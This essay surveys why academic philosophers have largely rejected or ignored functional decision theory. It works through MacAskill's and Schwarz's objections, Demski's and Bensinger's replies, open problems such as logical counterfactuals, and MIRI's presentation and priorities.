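In June 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog attacked FDT in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. He first said that one academic decision theorist accepted the theory, meaning Levinstein, but corrected the number to zero after learning that Levinstein didn't.

An undated profile at the University of Illinois calls Levinstein a proponent of FDT "(on some days)". The PhilPapers survey didn't ask about FDT, so it doesn't show how many philosophers accept it. A LessWrong commenter objected to counting only people who publish in philosophy journals, saying that the most accomplished philosophers now do some of their work at AI companies and independent institutes, and that many of them accept some form of FDT. Nobody seems to have counted how many do. But FDT's defenders don't deny that it has little support in universities.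 Buck Shlegeris, who worked at MIRI, spoke in 2019 of "academic unenthusiasm for our work".

Bentham's Bulldog treats the lack of support as evidence that FDT is false. He says that many newcomers to decision theory like something close to FDT, but nearly all specialists who hear of it reject it. He borrows a rule of thumb from the blogger Scott Alexander that experts are usually wrong when they refuse to engage with a critique and usually right when they write papers explaining why it fails.

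The fullest rejections of FDT by academics are a blog post by Schwarz and a forum post by the philosopher Will MacAskill, not papers. MacAskill apologised that his post was sloppier than a paper would be and noted how little academic decision theorists had said about FDT in public. Most of them have never published a verdict on it, and some may never have looked at it closely.

### Verdicts that philosophers reject

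*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) gives the simplest explanation, that FDT is wrong. MacAskill relies mainly on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. In his bomb case, an FDT agent who can see a live bomb in one of two boxes takes that box and burns to death rather than pay $100 for the other. She does so because the predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, would almost certainly have left the bomb out if her decision procedure returned that choice.

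Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, defended this verdict in the comments. He judges a choice by its expected value under the probabilities stated in the problem, before the agent sees anything. By that measure, it is better to be willing to take the bomb unless burning to death is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. Demski compares the agent who finds the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at very good odds, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. The comparison is imperfect because the agent, unlike the gambler, can still back out by taking the other box.

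A MIRI employee who had edited the Damascus article offered a milder case against Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent bets with a good predictor on a fair coin, and she can win $2 or lose $1. Either of them can refuse to pay afterwards, but the predictor pays only if he predicts that she would have paid had she lost. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs refuses to pay when she loses, since paying would gain her nothing. The predictor foresees this and doesn't pay when she wins, so she averages nothing. An agent who would pay averages 50 cents. A defender of the principle can agree that the agent should bind herself to pay before the toss, but deny that she has any reason to pay if she has lost and is not bound. Joyce takes the same position on precommitment in Newcomb's problem, so the new case brings the two sides no closer to agreement.

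MacAskill had a second objection to Demski's measure. Suppose an agent expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tastes both and prefers hummus. He argued that if she must choose by her original probabilities, she has to order avocado. Demski replied that she should use those probabilities to judge *policies*. Suppose she was initially 70% confident that she would prefer avocado, and a sandwich is worth 1 to her if it is the kind she prefers and 0 otherwise. Always ordering avocado then has an expected value of 0.7, while ordering whichever she prefers after tasting both has an expected value of 1.

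This answers the objection, but MacAskill also pointed out that the measure doesn't appear in the main FDT paper. Demski agreed that the paper "dropped the ball" here. He would have liked it to include a simple one-player game drawn as a branching tree. The best strategy in this game is the one with the highest expected value at the start, even if the player would later want to abandon it. Demski said nobody can construct an unfair problem in that setting.

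MacAskill next disputed the claim that FDT favours one-boxing. If a predictor knew only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, he argued, an FDT agent would take both. Neal made much the same argument in 2026 with his Norwegians and Italians. Demski was willing to accept two-boxing in some of these cases, but he suggested that the agent's decision might be linked to those of some of her compatriots. If she and 10% of Scots read the same fairy tale in childhood, and it shaped how they decide, then those 10% might choose differently if she did. Whether she should take one box depends on whether 10% is enough to change the prediction.

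MacAskill also thinks that FDT's advice changes too suddenly. Suppose a gene inclines people to take one box and also, through a purely physical process, puts the money in box B. An FDT agent takes both boxes. Now suppose that somebody checks for the gene and puts the money in by hand. If that person counts as a predictor, the FDT agent should take one box. We can imagine a long series of slightly more sophisticated checkers between these two cases, and somewhere in the series a tiny physical change must reverse the advice.

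Demski answered that every theory of expected value has such points, since an act worth 0.999 is rejected for one worth 1. But in Demski's example the two acts are almost equally good when the advice changes. In MacAskill's example, if the checker is right 99% of the time, one-boxing goes in a single step from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $979,000 better.

The Damascus article gives a better answer with its formula for an agent who is unsure which graph is correct. The value of one-boxing rises gradually with her confidence that the prediction depends on her algorithm, and it exceeds the value of two-boxing once that confidence reaches about 0.1%. MacAskill could reply that there is no fact for her to be confident about, because he holds that whether two physical processes run the same algorithm depends on how someone interprets their outputs. An example is a foreign calculator that puts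 a minus sign in front of every answer that ours shows without one.

The success of the Damascus article fits MacAskill's explanation fairly well, because Levinstein and Soares left out the verdicts that he and Schwarz find hardest to believe.

### An unfinished theory

A philosopher might also decline to adopt FDT because she can't tell what it recommends. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, said in a podcast interview that nobody had written up timeless, updateless and functional decision theory as precisely as CDT and EDT. She wasn't sure whether they were a real competitor or only "some intriguing ideas". MacAskill said FDT is a "promissory note" until it has an account of its counterfactuals.

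Bentham's Bulldog goes further and says that FDT never gives any advice. An agent who follows it must always ask what other computations would return if hers returned something different, and he thinks this question has no answer unless the computations are identical.

He considers an obvious repair, in which the agent asks how much money she would *expect* to have if she learned that her algorithm returned "one box". This needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, but it gives answers that FDT's defenders don't want. Suppose a gene makes people likely to two-box, and the predictor looks only for the gene. Learning that her algorithm returns "one box" would be evidence that the agent lacks the gene, so the repaired theory would tell her to take one box. Under FDT she should take both, as she does when the predictor bases its prediction on eye color.

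Letting the agent draw inferences only about other algorithms doesn't help. He imagines a version of the smoking lesion in which an algorithm detects the lesion, then damages the agent's health and makes her more likely to smoke. If her own algorithm returned "don't smoke", this would be evidence that the other algorithm had not affected her, so she would give up smoking for no benefit. The argument shows that the repaired theory would no longer be FDT. That needn't trouble everyone in the LessWrong tradition, since Dai originally leaned towards an agent who conditions on her own output, though he now says he doesn't know what to think.

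One LessWrong commenter answered with an example in which the agent can prove that her twin will choose as she does. The two play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, she in a red room and he in a blue one. Her program is written in C, and his is in an invented language that differs from C only in swapping capital and small letters. She supposes that FDT returns "cooperate" in her situation. The calculation remains valid if she exchanges "red" and "blue" throughout, so FDT also returns "cooperate" in the blue room. Translating a program into the other language never changes what it does, so her twin cooperates too. If she starts from "defect", the same steps show that both defect. She does better when both cooperate than when both defect, so she cooperates.

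The example refutes the claim that FDT never gives advice. But the proof works only because the two programs match exactly after translation. Bentham's Bulldog asked about a twin who is merely *similar*, and no such proof exists for that case.

Demski defended the theory more generally. He said that causal decision theorists also take their causal graphs as given and need to explain how an agent discovers them. He suspected that a robot playing against an exact simulation of itself would find it easier to learn that it controls the copy than to learn that the two are causally separate. He conceded that the problem of logical counterfactuals looked serious enough to be "damning" if another approach could avoid it, but he didn't think any could.

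The Journal of Philosophy published "Cheating Death in Damascus" even though the paper admits the gap, so an unfinished theory can pass peer review. But an unfinished theory is harder for other philosophers to use. Anyone applying FDT to a new case has to decide what depends on the agent's algorithm, as Levinstein and Soares had to do with Murder Lesion, and a different choice can reverse the recommendation.

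Levinstein and Soares left the theory of counterpossibles and the measure of similarity between algorithms to later work, and there is little sign that either followed. Levinstein's CV (2023) lists six papers as published in 2021 or forthcoming, and none of their titles suggests work on either problem. One of the six, written with Isaacs, uses FDT as a foil for EDT, and most of the others are about belief.

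Dai said that he and others had failed to find a rigorous version of UDT without serious open problems. He considered it a promising research direction but not yet a good decision theory. In 2026, one forum user maintained that FDT "is correct" despite its open problems, and that its rivals are wrong. Another replied that MIRI's researchers were confident only that the right theory belongs to a wider family, which they call logical decision theories, and that FDT was one attempt to formalise it, with known faults.

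The second user supported this with a list of researchers' statements compiled by the AI model Claude. Such a list needs checking, but its quotation from Dai matches *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, where he says he is "really not sure" that UDT is on the right track. The same user pointed to a newer proposal, MUPI, in which the agent is uncertain which program she is running. She treats her choice as evidence about her own program and any similar programs around her, so she never has to suppose anything impossible. Philosophers had good reason to wait if even sympathetic researchers are looking for a replacement.

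### Two questions under one name

In 2019, Shlegeris answered questions about his work on a forum for effective altruists. He said he thought he understood the criticisms by MacAskill and Schwarz and found them unpersuasive, but it troubled him to disagree with "the most obvious class of experts".

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had eased the worry somewhat by suggesting that academic decision theorists ask what makes a choice right, while MIRI's researchers ask how to design something that chooses well. He thought most causal decision theorists would agree that, if they could, they should stop doing the right thing and become the kind of person who ends up better off.

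A participant who leaned towards CDT made the distinction more exact. A *criterion of rightness* states what makes an act rational, such as that it can be expected to cause the most value, while a *decision procedure* is a method of choosing. Someone can accept the causal criterion without wanting anyone to use it as a decision procedure, because building a machine that takes one box may itself cause the most value. The participant didn't want AI systems that always act on CDT, and knew of a few others who held the same combination of views.

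MacAskill illustrates the difference with chess. Whoever checkmates first wins, but a player who wants to win does better to follow rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. He read the main FDT paper as mostly recommending a procedure, and concluded that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT. He proposed *global* CDT instead, which applies the causal standard to acts, characters and rules separately. On this view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma may be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. The first of four disputed points in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* is whether the right act can be one that the right sort of person would not do.

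Rob Bensinger of MIRI rejected the division. He said FDT belongs to an existing school in academic philosophy, which Preston Greene named "success-first" decision theory in 2018. Its members want a closer connection between being rational and doing well than the standard theories provide. Greene compares them to pharmaceutical researchers, who invent a treatment and then test whether it works. Bensinger didn't mention that the school is also linked to the Damascus article through Levinstein, who published a paper on consequentialism with Greene in 2020, the year the article came out.

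Bensinger also denied that good decisions in machines and in brains are separate subjects. People and calculators use different methods, but the same rules of arithmetic determine whether their answers are right. He thought CDT failed as a criterion too, because an agent who follows it would choose to replace it with a peculiar alternative. His example is a woman who gives up CDT on her 20th birthday and later has to coordinate her vote with friends who think as she does. She considers similarities that developed in the summer after her birthday, but ignores those from the summer before and from their childhood together.

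The participant who leaned towards CDT doubted that she would count even the later resemblances, because changing herself wouldn't cause her friends to vote differently. The participant accepted that an agent who follows CDT will sometimes want to stop following it, but considered this a weak objection. Utilitarians face a similar problem, since people who constantly calculate the general happiness may produce less of it, and few philosophers think this refutes utilitarianism. To the participant, it seemed worse for a theory to recommend an act that the agent knows will only do harm, as FDT does with the bomb. Bensinger answered that a general policy of never making things worse itself makes things worse, so even an agent who follows CDT would rather be rid of the policy. He also argued that refusing the bomb loses more value across the likely situations than it gains in the very rare one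 where the agent sees a bomb. The participant still thought that recommending the harmful act was the worse defect, but had only intuition to support this. Another participant suggested that there may be no criterion with every property people want, much as Kenneth Arrow proved for voting systems.

In July 2026 one forum writer proposed to end the dispute by describing what LessWrong's users do as "commitment theory", the study of what an agent would have wanted to bind herself to do. The agent makes one general commitment, as early as she can, to act on whatever commitment would have been best. If she later faces the bomb, she takes it because she is loyal to her earlier self, and she can admit that doing so is irrational. A causal decision theorist could accept nearly all of this if people can bind themselves so firmly. The writer grants that an agent would still have to work out which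 predictions depend on her, and thinks that LessWrong's original view is closer to the truth.

Christiano's explanation accounts for much of the confusion in these debates, but the Damascus article is evidence against it as the reason philosophers stayed away. Levinstein and Soares present FDT as a theory of rational action and compare it with CDT and EDT act by act. They leave out Soares's remark that he wants to *be* a certain kind of agent. If philosophers had thought that FDT answered a question outside their subject, a leading philosophy journal would have been unlikely to publish the article.

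### Ideas that philosophers already had

Some of Dai's readers told him that academics had good reason not to be excited, because they already knew the main ideas. Under Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of "resolute choice", an agent should settle on a plan and carry it out, even if another act looks better along the way. Introductory encyclopedia articles on the subject discuss it. One reader, who knew the academic work well, said that most philosophers consider resolute choice irrational or even senseless.

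This reader also matched the theories part by part. An agent who follows Meacham's cohesive decision theory and evaluates plans causally is roughly a CDT agent who never updates on what she observes. If she instead evaluates plans as evidence, she is roughly an EDT agent who never updates. If she uses Spohn's unusual version of CDT, which recommends one-boxing, she is close to an FDT agent.

Dai replied that nobody had combined the two ideas that, in his view, make up UDT. The first is that an agent should choose the policy that was best before she observed anything, and the second is that she is choosing the output of a computation that may run in many places. He cited the journal's decision as evidence, saying that Levinstein and Soares had searched the literature and would have told him if they had found the same theory, and that their referees evidently hadn't made them use an existing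 name.

This is fair evidence that FDT wasn't a copy of an earlier theory. It doesn't show how large the difference is, because the article hardly compares FDT with its predecessors. The reader also asked why this particular combination should interest philosophers when decision theories can differ in many other ways. Dai answered that his intuitions seemed common enough outside universities that he would have expected more academics to share them.

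The reception of the academic versions is evidence against explanations based on MIRI's outsider status. Meacham had an academic post and published in the ordinary way, yet his theory didn't win many followers either. He discussed its independent interest only in a footnote, and another of Dai's readers thought that few philosophers discuss the theory now. Philosophers still cite McClennen's book regularly, but according to the same reader, most of them disagree with it.

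### Presentation, priorities and manners

Dai thinks MIRI "mispositioned" FDT. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he suggests that more philosophers might have taken an interest if MIRI had presented this line of thought as a source of new problems instead of a clear advance. He says decision theory had one major open problem before this line of thought, the conflict between CDT and EDT over Newcomb's problem, and now has "a whole bunch more".

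One of them is about selfishness. A selfish person cares what happens to *her*, not to a copy of her somewhere else. A UDT agent can't have such preferences, because she ranks whole histories of the world and nothing in a history marks which person is "me". This matters in the bomb case if the predictor's simulation also sees a bomb. A selfish agent can reason that if she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, and if she is real, the bomb will kill her. She should therefore pay the $100. Dai has said that critics who appeal to such cases have a point about human beings, though perhaps not about AI systems.

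He also lists commitment races, in which agents who can predict each other each gain by committing first and forcing the other to give way. Another problem is how humans could apply the theory. A UDT agent can treat her resemblance to other agents as a mathematical question because she has her own source code, which people have never seen in their own case.

MIRI did present FDT as a solution. Its 2017 announcement claimed that FDT outperforms every earlier theory, and the published abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus* still says that FDT "simultaneously solves both sets of counterexamples". The journal accepted the article anyway, so Dai's diagnosis can't explain why philosophers published so little on FDT. It may better explain why so few of them developed the theory further. Philosophers have taken up XOR Blackmail, as a free-standing puzzle, more readily than FDT itself.

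It is less certain whether Dai's own list would have attracted them. The reader who had matched the theories went through all seven of his problems and found each unclear, misguided or easy to answer. Several are puzzles only for someone who already finds UDT attractive. A causal decision theorist, for example, doesn't need to ask how selfish people could follow UDT, because she doesn't want to follow it herself.

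Bensinger's explanation puts more of the responsibility on MIRI. He said in 2019 that it "just isn't very good at dialoguing with philosophers" and had too many competing priorities to put as much effort into the exchange as he wished. Demski, for example, said he hoped to write a long reply to MacAskill, but at the time he posted only a set of comments, some of them first written on MacAskill's draft. MIRI's researchers studied decision theory because the strange advice that CDT and EDT give suggested to them that nobody properly understood how choosing works, and they could make progress on that without convincing academic philosophers.

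MIRI's priorities also moved further away from philosophy journals. In November 2018 it announced new lines of research whose results it would keep private by default, and in January 2024 it said it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Levinstein and Soares had written the Damascus article before either announcement, though The Journal of Philosophy accepted it a year after the first.

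The article gives some support to Bensinger's explanation, since a good journal accepted it after a MIRI researcher and an academic philosopher worked on it together and revised it over several years. But the explanation accounts only for how little MIRI itself published. Philosophers often develop theories whose inventors have lost interest or died, and since 2020 any philosopher could have started from a published statement of FDT.

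In October 2022, Schwarz mentioned another reason, which he called anecdotal. He said that people usually defend FDT with "hubris", while philosophers like discussions in which each side takes the other's arguments seriously. He was answering a commenter who had accused him of "major mistakes" and called them "very concerning". Other remarks by FDT's defenders fit his description. Shlegeris, for instance, said that philosophers tend to be "pretty ineffective" at answering the philosophical questions he cares about.

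Both sides have been rude. Bentham's Bulldog calls FDT "devoid of genuine content", and one of his readers complained that critics never acknowledge that a theory they reject might still contain important ideas. LessWrong users voted his post down to −13 at one count, while it stood at 7 on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Schwarz and MacAskill both took FDT seriously enough to work through its details, and both still thought that an agent who can see what is in front of her should act on what she sees. Schwarz thought the main paper publishable after more revision, and he answered comments on his blog for years. MacAskill described his critique as a sign of respect for the people who developed the theory. Bad manners may well put philosophers off reading forum posts, but they don't explain well why those who did read about FDT disagreed with it.
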